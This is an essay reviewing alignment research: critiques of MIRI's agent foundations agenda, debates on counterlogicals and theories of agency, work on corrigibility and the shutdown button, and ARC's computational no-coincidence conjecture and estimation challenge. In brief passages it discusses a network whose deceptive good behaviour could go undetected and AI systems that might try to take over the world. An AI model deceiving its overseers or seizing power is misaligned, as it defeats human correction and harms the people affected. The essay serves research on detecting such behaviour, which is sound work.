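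The same objection can be decisive or nearly harmless, depending on what the theory is for. The algorithm for logical induction is much too slow to use, which is a serious problem for someone who wants to build a system from the theory but a minor one for someone who only wants to know what good reasoning about unproved statements looks like. If advanced AI consists of neural networks that nobody understands, a predictive theory has to cover them. A theory for building a different kind of system doesn't have to, but it will come too late if the neural networks arrive first.

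MIRI's researchers didn't always specify which account they were defending. Rice and Manheim quote Soares as saying in 2017 that the problems should help "in a gestalt way" with many kinds of failure, which fits deconfusion best. They found no MIRI researcher who had argued for prediction, but thought some critics, including Dewey, seemed to attribute that view to MIRI. Some of the dispute over relevance may therefore have been about a goal MIRI didn't have.

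Vagueness hurt the agenda most when reviewers tried to judge its relevance to alignment. Most of the formal problems in the reviewed papers were exact enough for an expert to check the answers, and one reviewer found gaps in a proof, which Taylor then filled. But there was no agreed test for whether solving these problems brought aligned AI any closer, so reviewers had to supply their own.

### The second grant and MIRI's turn away

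In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Its thinking had changed mainly because of a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine learning researcher interested in AI safety. It had also by then made more grants in the area, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement of MIRI's approach. It remained sceptical of the research on balance, but was now more confident that it had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable.

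Soares told Open Philanthropy that the papers on inductive coherence and delayed feedback were interesting mainly in combination. The external reviewers in 2016 judged each paper by itself, and none of them saw logical induction, the result that combined the two. They could fairly call the separate theorems unimpressive, but without that result they couldn't see what the theorems were for.

MIRI was already spreading its efforts in 2016, when it announced a second agenda closer to machine learning. From 2017 it concentrated on new research that involved much more engineering. At the end of 2020 it judged that this research had largely failed, and in 2023 it began to put policy and public communication first. Before the Agent Foundations team left in 2024, MIRI considered giving the team a different focus or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's legal and financial umbrella.

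MIRI praised the team's work but said it was ending its support because time was short. It had thus come to share some of the reviewers' pessimism, though the reviewers had doubted that the results would apply to real systems even if they arrived in time. A commenter on the announcement asked why an organisation that wanted to halt AI development would stop funding research that could benefit from a halt. Someone who appears to work at MIRI replied that it still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski wrote that he had been out of work for just over a month, had not yet secured a grant, and had set up a page where readers could pay for his research directly.

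## Is the charge that the agendas were ill-posed sound?

The charge is right about the agendas' broadest questions, and MIRI had already admitted as much. In a 2018 post for MIRI, Soares raised several questions about what it means for an AI system to reason about the real world, then remarked that "all these questions are likely confused". The remaining dispute is whether people can make progress on such questions, and how they would find out if they weren't.

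Critics have given four different reasons to doubt the agendas. The researchers may have nothing outside their own heads to correct them, the things they are looking for may not exist, agency may not have a neat formal theory, or established fields may already supply the concepts that the agendas describe as missing. Some of these reasons conflict. If the concepts are already available, for example, then there was something to find, and MIRI could have asked sharper questions about it from the start.

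### What could show the researchers that they were wrong?

Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, kept his distance from AI alignment for years before joining OpenAI for a year to work on it. Aaronson (2023), in *Reform AI Alignment*, explains that scientists generally want data or a clear mathematical theory, or at least "something external to yourself that can tell you when you're wrong". He thought that until very recently alignment had neither.

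In an April 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, he compared alignment with two fields that each had one of these. Theorists of quantum computing had hardly any interesting experiments until about 2020, but by the 1990s they had written down exactly what a quantum computer would be. People who work on deep learning have almost no theory to explain their success, but they can try things out on an enormous scale. Aaronson thought progress was almost impossible without either, and that reasoning about arbitrarily powerful minds resembled theology. (He didn't mean this as an insult.)

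Aaronson did see one way to make progress in such a field, by breaking off a small piece that has a clear theory of its own. MIRI's researchers had done this with logical uncertainty. Garrabrant's group spent about six months failing the Benford test, and an algorithm's failure on that test can be proved whatever its inventor thinks of it. So he went too far in suggesting that alignment had no clear mathematics at all.

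But the Benford test could only reveal Garrabrant's mistakes about logical uncertainty, not whether logical uncertainty was the right subproblem to work on. Aaronson's discussion of P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, suggests a way to judge this. Nobody has answered the question, but people have solved several problems that, as far as he can tell, any route to an answer would have to solve, and he counts this as progress. He can make this judgement because he knows what an answer would be. It is much less clear what solving alignment would look like, so it is harder to tell what every route must include. This difficulty also affects the work Aaronson prefers, making present-day language models safer, because he defends it by the same comparison with P versus NP.

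Soares had defended MIRI's work five years earlier, writing that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle" and that MIRI was still confused about how to name the alignment problem. On this view, the lack of an external check is a reason to work on naming the problem, because nobody can check answers to it until it has been stated.

His example is an AI system that reasons about the real world. Some dangers seem to arise only in such systems. The game-playing programs Deep Blue and AlphaGo wouldn't try to take over the world however much computing power they had, because they only reason about a board. But the difference is hard to define. A system needn't include the true laws of physics among the possibilities it considers, since ancient hunter-gatherers reasoned well about the world without knowing any of them. Perhaps it needs a small internal model of reality, but then someone has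 to explain why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts as one and a chessboard doesn't.

Soares thinks this kind of work has already been useful. He says that in 1998 even serious thinkers about AI risk, including colleagues of his, said things that now sound confused, such as that the economy is already superintelligent or that people could just unplug a dangerous machine. By 2018, he says, a 14-year-old could avoid these confusions by reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Soares also compares deconfusion to the work of James Clerk Maxwell, who expressed in a few equations what Michael Faraday had needed hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams to convey. This comparison doesn't answer Aaronson's objection, because Faraday's notes came from a laboratory, where he could correct his ideas by experiment.

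Soares acknowledged that the evidence for MIRI's progress was mostly abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding let people do. That left the researchers' own sense of progress as the main guide. In the same post, Soares described MIRI's new, more engineering-heavy research as exciting, with useful connections appearing between strands that had looked unrelated, and wrote that none of the people involved expected it to die soon. Two years later, at the end of 2020, MIRI judged that this research had largely failed. MIRI deserves credit for noticing, but its researchers' excitement had been a poor guide. Outsiders had little chance to spot the trouble first, because MIRI had decided to keep the technical details private.

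### Are counterlogicals there to be found?

In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a forum thread from the summer of 2026, mathematicians and alignment researchers discussed what mathematicians might do about the risks of AI. One commenter thought many open problems in agent foundations are either ill-defined or too hard. The commenter's example of an ill-defined problem was finding something that behaves like counterlogicals, which the commenter called "nonexistent objects". A working mathematician in the thread had the same impression.

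It matters whether such things exist, because people usually sharpen a concept by looking at examples. Anyone who wanted to define "procedure" in 1928 could start from long multiplication. But nobody can inspect a case in which 17 × 23 is 392, or in which a program with no random input does something other than what it does. The commenter concluded that even listing the properties counterlogicals should have requires philosophical progress.

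The standard account of "what would have happened" does not help. It counts "if A were true, B would be true" as correct if B is true in all the possible situations that are most like the real one except that A is true. If A is logically impossible, there are no such situations, so the statement counts as correct whatever B is. If an agent provably takes the five-dollar bill, then its taking the ten is logically impossible, and the account counts it as correct both that the agent would have got ten dollars by taking the ten and that it would have got nothing.

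A defender can reply that finding out which properties can't hold together is itself a result. As a small example, suppose someone wants an account of counterlogicals with two properties. First, "if A were true, B would be true" should be correct whenever B provably follows from A. Second, some statements of this form should be incorrect when A is impossible, since otherwise they are useless for comparing actions. In standard logic everything follows from an impossibility, so no account can have both properties.

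Researchers have found larger results of this kind on neighbouring topics. Once it was clear that no program could have all seventeen properties on the list for logical uncertainty, Garrabrant and colleagues knew they had to give up Gaifman's property. Thornley's theorems about the shutdown button similarly show which assumptions a designer has to break.

Philosophers have also built formal accounts on which some counterlogicals are correct and others aren't. Kocurek and Jerzak, in *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals*, start from statements that imagine a change in how people use words. Someone who says "if Pluto still counted as a planet, there would be nine planets" is imagining a different use of "planet" in the same solar system. They extend this to logical words, so someone who wonders what would follow if a law of logic failed is imagining different meanings for words such as "not"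 and "or".

So the claim that nothing behaves like a counterlogical is too strong. It is less clear that this is what an embedded agent needs. The agent has to work out how much money it would have if a certain program had a different output, and a new meaning for "not" doesn't seem to give that amount.

The defence is also limited, because proving that requirements conflict means first stating them exactly, which takes a good deal of sharpening. Logical uncertainty had a long list of broadly accepted requirements, but counterlogicals have only fragments, such as Benson-Tilsen's result about playing chicken with the universe. An impossibility theorem about counterlogicals would be real progress, but nobody has agreed yet on what it should be about.

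The commenter also complained that some of the problems are too hard, which is a separate charge. Most questions about arbitrary programs are intractable because programs are so complicated and varied, and researchers in agent foundations have relied on proofs about programs from the beginning. Such questions can still be sharp, as the halting problem is. Sharpening the question about counterlogicals might produce another exact problem that nobody can solve. The commenter didn't think progress was impossible, but wanted formal versions of the problems that are tractable and still relevant to AI.

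### Will agency turn out to be as neat as computation?

Altair's 2025 essay *Agent foundations* compares the field to theoretical computer science. Once people had a good definition of computation, they could work out a great deal about it without checking it against the physical world. They designed programming languages before there were computers to run them, and developed much of the theory of quantum computing before there were quantum computers. Altair hopes for something similar with agents. He spends his time reading mathematics, thinking and trying to prove theorems, and has never felt that he needed to run an experiment next.

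In a comment below the essay, a self-described outsider to AI safety objects that computation may be an exception. The commenter draws on a remark by Conor Leahy, who works on AI safety, that many concepts make sense intuitively but have never had a neat formal definition. Comparing agency with computation assumes that agency is also an exception.

Philosophers have yet to find a neat definition of knowledge. Someone who glances at a stopped clock when it happens to be right has a true belief about the time and a reasonable basis for it, but doesn't seem to *know* the time. Philosophers have proposed many definitions to handle cases like this, and others have kept finding counterexamples. Everyone can recognise ordinary cases of knowledge, just as everyone could recognise mechanical calculation in 1928, so recognising examples doesn't guarantee a neat definition.

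Altair argues that people lack understanding of information they already have. He contrasts the study of agents with chemistry, where everyday observation isn't nearly enough to work out what matter is made of, so chemists had to do experiments. He thinks people already know the laws underlying AI, namely the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms, and are trying to work out what those laws lead to. For example, they would like to know what fraction of capable systems would seek power and resources whatever their goals were. He believes that existing knowledge already settles his questions, just as the axioms of arithmetic settle a conjecture before anyone has proved it.

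This explains why Altair doesn't run experiments, but it doesn't show that the answer will be neat. Physicists know the laws that govern air and water, but forecasters still need huge simulations to predict the weather. Another commenter thought that agency might be like this. Researchers can prove some elegant theorems about complex systems, but they can learn much of what these systems do only by observing or simulating them.

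The same commenter pointed out that surprising observations can guide a theory, and gave Kleiber's law as an example. An animal's energy use grows roughly as its mass to the power ¾, so an animal 16 times as heavy uses only about 8 times as much energy. People found this pattern by measuring animals, and theorists later derived it from how blood vessels and similar networks branch. Without the measurements, the theorists would hardly have known there was a pattern to derive.

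Altair had also written that Turing was trying to understand computation so that people could build better computers. A commenter pointed out that Turing was trying to solve Hilbert and Ackermann's Entscheidungsproblem, and Altair welcomed the correction. It weakens his comparison, because he has no problem like that to work towards.

The outsider also asked why a theory of agency shouldn't apply to people or to existing AI systems. Altair gave two answers that are hard to reconcile. In the essay, he writes that existing AI models don't display the phenomenon he wants to understand, so experiments on them are no use to him. In the comments, he says he is trying to build a theory that can make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. Successful predictions about current systems will mean little if those systems aren't the right kind of agent, and if they are, experiments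 on them might already be useful. Altair's own explanation is that he has no theory ready to check. He had been working on it for a little over three years, and wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more.

One commenter did offer a prediction that had already been tested. It was that language models, without extra training, would be fairly good at predicting the kind of sequences Solomonoff's predictor was meant for, and apparently they are. The commenter called the connection very loose, but the example shows that this sort of theory can lead to an experiment.

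### Do existing fields already supply the concepts?

The most direct attack on the word "confused" came from inside the field, in *We are confused about agency*, which Cole Wyeth published on 17 February 2026. Wyeth is a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Waterloo, and one of his advisers is Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI.

Wyeth thinks the phrase partly signals membership in the research culture that grew up around MIRI. He also asks who "we" are. If it means everyone, the speaker needs to know several large literatures well enough to be sure that none contains the answer, but Wyeth finds that this research culture tends to value cleverness over scholarship. If it means humanity as a whole, the remedy might be better teaching, because the public is often confused about things that specialists understand. People usually use the phrase to support a research agenda,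 so they seem to mean everyone.

A commenter, apparently the AI researcher Richard Ngo, replied that Wyeth had misread the claim. Researchers do have a theory of agency, that an agent maximizes expected utility, but its anomalies and limitations suggest that a much better theory can be found. The commenter wanted people to treat the clearest anomalies as clues. The five-and-ten problem, in which an agent goes wrong by comparing its options, looks like one of these anomalies.

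Wyeth answered that expected-utility theory works quite well for ideal agents, but that he didn't expect a very clean theory of bounded agents (those with limited computing power). He thought there might be several theories for different aspects of agency, which would share some principles, and that the work of connecting them might never end. Another commenter objected that flaws in one theory usually point to a better one that contains it. If $T_b$ is a theory of agents with computing power $b$, the commenter argued, then $T_b$ should become the theory of ideal agents as $b \to \infty$. Wyeth agreed that a clean theory of bounded agents would have this property, but pointed out that this doesn't prove such a theory exists.

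He is right about that. Chess programs use many different shortcuts, and which work best depends on the opponent and on the time and memory available. Given unlimited time, many of these programs would converge on perfect play, but knowing this gives a programmer very little help in writing one that plays well in three minutes.

Ngo then conceded that his argument relied on there being a clean new theory to find, and that he hadn't recognised this as the main point of disagreement. His reasons for optimism go beyond the anomalies. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he holds that the principles of agency are the same at every scale, so evidence from economics, sociology and politics can help. If so, a theory that covers both people and companies ought to be possible. Neither side gave much evidence on whether there is a clean theory to find, and the anomalies don't settle it, because one would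 expect them both if a better theory exists and if bounded agents are simply messy.

Benson-Tilsen brought up biology before Darwin in a comment, and added that even the biologists of 1900 lacked basic concepts because they didn't know how genes switch each other on and off. Wyeth suspects that agency is now understood more formally and in a more unified way than biology was in 1800, but says he doesn't know the history well enough to be sure.

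By the end, Wyeth and Benson-Tilsen agreed that people lack the concepts they need to align AI, but they still disagreed about what to work on. Wyeth wants to study particular questions such as trust, and thinks it is a mistake to study "what a mind is" when one wants to know "what trust is". Benson-Tilsen replied that a capable system may rewrite itself, and that without understanding minds more generally, one can't tell whether the system will keep the feature one cares about.

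The work on corrigibility gives some support to both of them. Researchers stated exact versions of the question with ordinary tools, mainly probability, utility and game theory, as Wyeth would expect. But those tools didn't settle which version was right, so existing fields apparently lacked the concept needed to make it a single question.

### If outsiders can't be shown the problem

In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, someone asked Benson-Tilsen and other researchers which open alignment problems seemed to matter. Benson-Tilsen, who had been out of the field for a couple of years, answered that it isn't feasible to point people at the parts of the problem that matter. In his experience, people don't let difficult questions grow over many years, keep the size of the whole problem in mind while making progress on it, or treat their basic ideas as provisional for long enough. He also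 offered several other explanations, the last being that he might be "deluded".

If Benson-Tilsen is right, the fact that outsiders rarely take up agent foundations is no evidence against it, and a lukewarm review such as Open Philanthropy's is very weak evidence. Only insiders could judge the work, and they might easily mistake a shared taste for insight. This would protect the defence of deconfusion from much criticism, though he doesn't seem to be using the view for that purpose. He thinks that three times all the alignment research of the past two decades would not come close to solving the problem, and he would rather have mathematicians work on raising human intelligence.

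His view still leaves the defence open to some testing, because it concerns how to pass on a question, while Soares's claim is about how to pass on an answer. Soares learned to think clearly about infinity without anyone first showing him which confusion of 1700 was the important one. If researchers clear up a confusion about agency, other people should be able to learn what they found. But this test works only after the researchers have succeeded, and nobody has said how long that should take, so until then a programme making slow progress can't be told apart from one making none.

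Benson-Tilsen's claim is also testable. Researchers at several universities took up the shutdown problem after reading about it, so outsiders have worked on at least one part that MIRI considered important. In the same 2026 thread, a *Math for AI safety* author announced a public collection of open problems for mathematicians under eight research agendas, based on more than a hundred pages that Claude and GPT had generated. If mathematicians solve many of them, Benson-Tilsen could still say that these weren't the parts that mattered. For a fair test, he or someone who shares his view would have to say beforehand roughly which problems would count. If nobody can do that, a funder can't tell deep problems from badly chosen ones.

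### Signs that clarification is working

A programme that begins with confusions can still produce evidence along the way, such as people independently reaching the same conclusions. A commenter on *We are confused about agency* listed about twenty things and asked Wyeth which were agents. He said yes to a nematode worm, an ant swarm and Amazon, no to evolution by natural selection, and was undecided about a thermostat. One could give the same list to twenty researchers separately and see how often they agree, then teach half of them a proposed theory of agency and test everyone again with new examples. If the theory is good, those who learned it should agree more often, including about cases the lessons didn't cover.

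Agreement between researchers is better evidence when they have different backgrounds. Garrabrant and Demski converged on similar ideas about logical uncertainty, but they came from the same small community. Church and Turing had much less contact while working on their definitions. The same standard applies to claims of confusion. Benson-Tilsen says he looked through several fields for the understanding that alignment needs and found very little, and that if many other people did the same, one could be fairly confident that the understanding doesn't exist yet. So far there are only a few such reports, and in one of them Wyeth says, by contrast, that existing work has generally turned out to model agency better than he expected.

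Another sign is that questions get closed. Researchers may find an answer, prove that there isn't one, or see why the question was a bad one, like the child who learns about time zones. A question doesn't close just because they leave or run out of money. The grain of truth problem closed in 2016, and the question of whether the original form of utility indifference makes an agent protect its shutdown button is also closed. The question of what an agent should believe about actions it provably won't take has stayed open. It is best to write down beforehand what would close a question, as Garrabrant did with the Benford test, because otherwise people may count any neat theorem as success.

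One commenter on Wyeth's essay set a more demanding standard. A nuclear engineer can calculate a power plant's output and radiation, and predict how it might fail, before anyone builds it. The commenter will feel confused about agency until people can design agents in the same way. This describes the final goal well, but it would be too strict a test of work in progress, because even a very successful clarification might leave years of engineering to do.

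Finally, other people should be able to learn the concepts, apply them to cases their teacher never mentioned, and sometimes show that the teacher is wrong. Logical induction does well by this standard, because researchers outside MIRI have used the idea in their own theorems. The 2015 requirements for corrigibility also do fairly well, since Carey and others used them to find faults in new proposals.

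Persuading people can be mistaken for making them less confused. The mathematician who started the 2026 thread reported that private conversations had led about twenty acquaintances to put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 5%, and thought this may have worked only because they already knew and trusted each other. Those acquaintances may be right, but their change of mind is little evidence that the concepts behind the argument are coherent. Soares's account of 1998 to 2018 has the same weakness. It describes both people learning to avoid bad arguments and more people coming to share his concern, and only the first is a sign that anyone became less confused.

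## What does a sharp statement of an alignment question gain and lose?

A sharp statement gives outside researchers, and now AI systems, something to work on. It can also leave out part of the worry that prompted it, so that an answer settles less than hoped. The no-coincidence conjecture illustrates both effects. It comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, and began as a hunch about neural networks.

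### A worry about networks, restated for circuits

ARC wants to explain why a trained neural network does well at its task, completely enough to estimate how often the network would do something catastrophic in situations nobody has tested. The explanation needn't make sense to people, as long as a computer can use it. But the plan fails if networks can behave well for no reason.

In *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center explains that he and his colleagues rely on a principle of the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that whenever something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. For example, nobody has proved that the ten digits appear equally often in π, but if 3 made up 11% of them, mathematicians would expect somebody to find an explanation, even if it fell short of a proof. Researchers disagree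 about this intuition, and Neyman found it hard to argue about anything so informal, so he wanted a version that is definitely true or false.

Neyman's version is about reversible circuits of logic gates that take in $3n$ bits and return $3n$ bits. Reversible means that different inputs always give different outputs. The outrageous coincidence, which he calls $P$, is that no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros.

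Suppose a circuit scrambles its inputs at random. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros, and each has a chance of $2^{-n}$ of giving an output that does too. The chance that none of them does is

$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For $n = 10$, about a million inputs would each have to avoid an outcome that has a 1 in 1,024 chance, and the probability that they all do is roughly $10^{-445}$. Yet some circuits have $P$ for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns $n$ final zeros into $n$ final ones.

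The conjecture is that there is always a reason of some kind, and that someone could write it down briefly. More exactly, there is a fast program $V$ (one that runs in polynomial time) that receives a circuit together with a string of advice and either accepts or rejects. It meets two conditions:

- For every circuit that has $P$, some advice of reasonable length makes $V$ accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes $V$ accept.

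The advice is a kind of certificate, but it doesn't have to prove $P$. Suppose a circuit leaves its first $n$ bits alone and thoroughly scrambles the other $2n$. Only $2^n$ cases then matter, so the circuit has $P$ by luck with probability about $1/e$, or 37%. $V$ must accept every such circuit that has $P$. If it can't distinguish those from the rest, it must accept all circuits of this kind, including those without $P$, on the grounds that the untouched bits make $P$ plausible.

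If the 99% were 100%, $V$ could accept only circuits that have $P$, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Roughly, this means that whenever no input makes a circuit do some particular thing, there is a short proof of that fact. ARC's researchers think NP = coNP is false. In the comments on the forum version of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, one of them explains that the last 1% matters so much because nearly all random objects look random, but a few don't.

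ARC had to discard several earlier versions of the conjecture. The first was about counting triangles in random graphs, and ARC could prove it only because the setting was too simple to be interesting. The second was about ordinary circuits with a single output bit, where the coincidence was that the output is always 1. But a program can check that fairly well without any advice, by running the circuit on a few random inputs. Many natural kinds of random circuit also give the same output for every input, so always getting a 1 is not surprising. A third version, about circuits that never output a string of zeros, avoided the first of these two problems, and reversible circuits seem to avoid both. ARC had the present conjecture by 2023 and published it in February 2025. Neyman would revise the wording if somebody found a trick that makes the conjecture trivially true.

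### When the question makes sense for networks

ARC cares about neural networks, and used circuits because random networks were hard to handle. Aaronson, in *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk from October 2025, describes the version for networks. The network returns a list of $n$ numbers, and the coincidence is that no input makes all of them negative. (He suggests thinking of an all-negative output as the one in which the AI kills everybody.)

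This is surprising only if a random network treats different inputs roughly independently. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, showed that whether it does depends on the activation function $\sigma$, which each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

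Take two different inputs, and let $k$ be the correlation between the sums they produce at the same neuron, over all random choices of the weights. In a very wide network these sums are nearly Gaussian, meaning that they follow a bell curve. If the weights are scaled so that the sums neither grow nor shrink on average, the correlation one layer later is

$$\mathcal{C}(k) = \frac{E[\sigma(z_1)\,\sigma(z_2)]}{E[\sigma(z)^2]} = c_0 + c_1 k + c_2 k^2 + \dots,$$

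where $z$, $z_1$ and $z_2$ are standard Gaussian variables and $z_1$ and $z_2$ have correlation $k$. The coefficients are never negative and add up to 1. The first is

$$c_0 = \frac{E[\sigma(z)]^2}{E[\sigma(z)^2]}.$$

If $\sigma$ has a nonzero mean, $c_0$ is positive, and even two uncorrelated inputs become correlated. With ReLU, the correlation rises from 0 to 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and continues towards 1. Such a deep random network responds to almost all inputs in the same way. If one input avoids the all-negative output, the others probably will too, so there is no coincidence to explain.

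If the mean is zero, $c_0$ disappears. Every remaining term has a factor of $k$, and unless $\sigma$ is linear, some have a factor of $k^2$ or higher. Any correlation between −1 and 1 therefore gets closer to zero with every layer. Dunbar and Aaronson conclude that wide random networks have nearly independent outputs exactly when $\sigma$ is nonlinear and $E[\sigma(z)] = 0$. The function tanh qualifies because its positive and negative halves cancel out. ReLU qualifies if one first subtracts its mean:

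$$\sigma(z) = \text{ReLU}(z) - \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

The shift is about 0.40. (The written version of Aaronson's talk has $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, about 0.56, which is too large.)

The theorem relies on an approximation for wide networks, and the width may have to grow exponentially with the depth. Even then, the outputs are further from independent than those of random reversible circuits, but networks are closer to what people want to understand.

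Exact statements are also easy to get slightly wrong. Dunbar and Aaronson end with a formal conjecture about tanh networks whose inputs have $n$ bits. Each of the $2^n$ inputs has a $2^{-n}$ chance of producing an all-negative output, so about 37% of random networks should avoid such an output by luck. The conjecture requires a verifier that has certificates for all of these networks but for at most 1% of random networks. As printed, it is therefore almost certainly false, for a reason unrelated to explaining networks. In Aaronson's talk the inputs have $2n$ bits, so random networks should almost never avoid an all-negative output by luck.

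### Would an answer settle the worry?

Aaronson doubts the conjecture. He thinks that when a network never gives the bad output, the reason may by default be totally inscrutable. But he likes that the question has an answer, and he expects people to learn something from either answer about the prospects of understanding networks from the inside. The question could also provide the external check that he found missing from alignment in 2023.

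The conjecture is either true or false, but it may be hard to prove which. If NP = coNP, the conjecture is true, so an unconditional refutation would also prove that NP ≠ coNP, and therefore that P ≠ NP. Neyman suspects that the usual axioms of mathematics are too weak to prove the conjecture, because they probably can't rule out that some circuit has $P$ by sheer luck. People are more likely to refute it by assuming that some form of encryption is secure, or to find a particular $V$ that nobody manages to fool.

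Encryption also worries a former ARC intern who left unconvinced by the organisation's approach and changed their mind about part of it after a conversation with Aaronson. In *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, the former intern expects any very ambitious version of the principle to fail, partly because encryption can hide the reason for a circuit's behaviour from anyone without the secret key. This may not refute ARC's conjecture, which requires only that good advice *exists*, since the advice could include the key. But it matters a great deal for ARC's purpose, because a certificate that nobody can find doesn't help anyone decide whether an AI system is safe. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), an ARC researcher says that ARC plans to get around this by watching a network during training and recording its structure as it forms.

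If the conjecture is true, short certificates exist for circuits, and perhaps for random networks with some surprising property, but it would not follow that a trained network's good behaviour has one. Neyman acknowledges that the advice also might not be an explanation in any ordinary sense. If the conjecture is false, he says, ARC may lose faith that networks can be explained and look for a new direction. Dunbar and Aaronson think that people should then expect to find inscrutable circuits inside AI models. That inference seems too quick, because the conjecture is about *every* circuit that has $P$. Rare, atypical circuits would be enough to refute it, and training might never produce anything like them.

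A researcher who worked at ARC until January 2025 raised a different problem in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. Some of what a network has learned has no deeper explanation. "Obama" often follows "Barack" because that is the man's name. But if ARC's method may accept this as a brute fact, it might also accept that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, and deception could then go undetected. In 2026 someone at ARC replied that the plan had changed. ARC now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system, and to treat only facts about the outside data as brute. For instance, it should be possible to estimate how much losing its queen reduces a chess program's chances more accurately than by playing out many games. This target is more ambitious, and a failure to meet it would be harder to excuse.

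Other parts of ARC's plan are still far from sharp. Its researchers want "mechanistic" estimates, which never assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour, but they admit they have no clear definition of "mechanistic". They would also like to detect when a network does well on some input for the wrong reasons, but nobody has turned that into a well-defined conjecture. And they have recently spent very little time on what an AI system should be aligned *to*. These less precise parts are closer to the original worry than the conjecture about circuits is.

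Aaronson ran into a similar difficulty with interactive proofs, which OpenAI hoped he would apply to alignment when it recruited him in 2022. In an interactive proof, a weak checker questions a powerful prover that may be lying. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look the same to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. He can hide the balls behind his back, swap them or not, show them again and ask whether he swapped them. If the friend can't see a difference, the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. Computer scientists have proved that such questioning works for a very wide range of mathematical statements, and OpenAI's researchers wanted to know whether people could check a superhuman AI in the same way. But the theorems apply only to a statement that is already exact, and "this AI will be nice and will do what I want"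 isn't. Aaronson asks whether making it exact isn't "90% of the problem".

### What strangers have done

The conjecture attracted outsiders quickly. Glauber De Bona, a computer scientist who had left an assistant professorship to work independently, asked in the comments whether "99% of random circuits" was meant to include circuits that have $P$. In March 2025, three weeks after ARC's post, he published *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, which proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. Dunbar was an undergraduate when he and Aaronson worked on random networks. Neither result required years of immersion in alignment. Benson-Tilsen thinks the parts of alignment that matter do require this, though he could reply that this work isn't one of those parts.

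In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned another of its questions into a public contest with at least $100,000 in prizes, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. Contestants receive the weights of a random ReLU network and have to estimate each neuron's average output over Gaussian inputs, using a fixed amount of computation. The obvious method is to run the network on many random inputs and average the results. ARC hopes contestants can do better by looking at the weights.

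This is easy in the first layer. If the squares of a neuron's weights add up to $s^2$, the sum that reaches it is Gaussian with standard deviation $s$, so its average output is exactly $s/\sqrt{2\pi}$. In later layers the sums are not quite Gaussian and depend on one another, and small errors build up. ARC already has an algorithm that beats sampling on such networks. The networks in the last round had 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

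Entrants don't need to know anything about AI safety, and the host allowed entries developed with the help of language models, according to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open*. But the score doesn't fully capture what the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants. ARC set aside two further prizes, of $10,000 and $20,000, for the methods that most improve its understanding. It could define the estimation task exactly, but it has to judge understanding for itself, so it picks the winners of these prizes at its own discretion. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* warn that it is less interested in "opaque LLM-optimized code".

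The mathematician Lionel Levine has tried to recruit strangers on a larger scale. His *Math for AI safety* sorts the subject by mathematical field, so that a probabilist or a logician can go straight to a suitable section, and each section ends with an open problem that needs no experience in AI safety. When a formal system has a proof, $k$ symbols long, of "if $S$ is provable, then $S$", it can also prove $S$, by Löb's theorem. The logicians' problem is to find the length of the shortest proof of $S$. An explicit answer would let researchers work out how much computing two programs need to cooperate by proving things about each other. The problem is sharp once someone has fixed the formal system and a way of coding its formulas as numbers. Its relevance is open to the same doubt that Open Philanthropy's reviewers had about MIRI's work on formal proof.

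ARC has found that it can hand only some of its problems to academics. One of its researchers reports that the work on estimating averages is easy to divide up, because people in different fields can each take the kind of function they know best. The work on realistic data currently requires too much background to hand off. An organisation that relies on outsiders will therefore tend to progress faster on its sharper problems, whether or not those are the most important.

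### What machines have done

AI systems are strangers too, and they are now very good at sharp problems. In July 2026, months before he announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Levent Alpöge refuted the Jacobian conjecture with the help of Anthropic's model Fable, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports. The conjecture is about maps that send each point to another point by polynomial formulas. If such a map stretches or shrinks every small volume by the same factor (its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant), it was supposed to have an inverse that is also given by polynomials. Alpöge posted a map on X that sends the point $(x, y, z)$ to the point with coordinates

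$$
\begin{aligned}
&(1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),\\
&y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy),\\
&2x - 3x^2y - x^3z.
\end{aligned}
$$

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends both $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$ and $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ to $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$, so it has no inverse. Anyone who can multiply fractions can check that the two points have the same image, without knowing how the model found the map.

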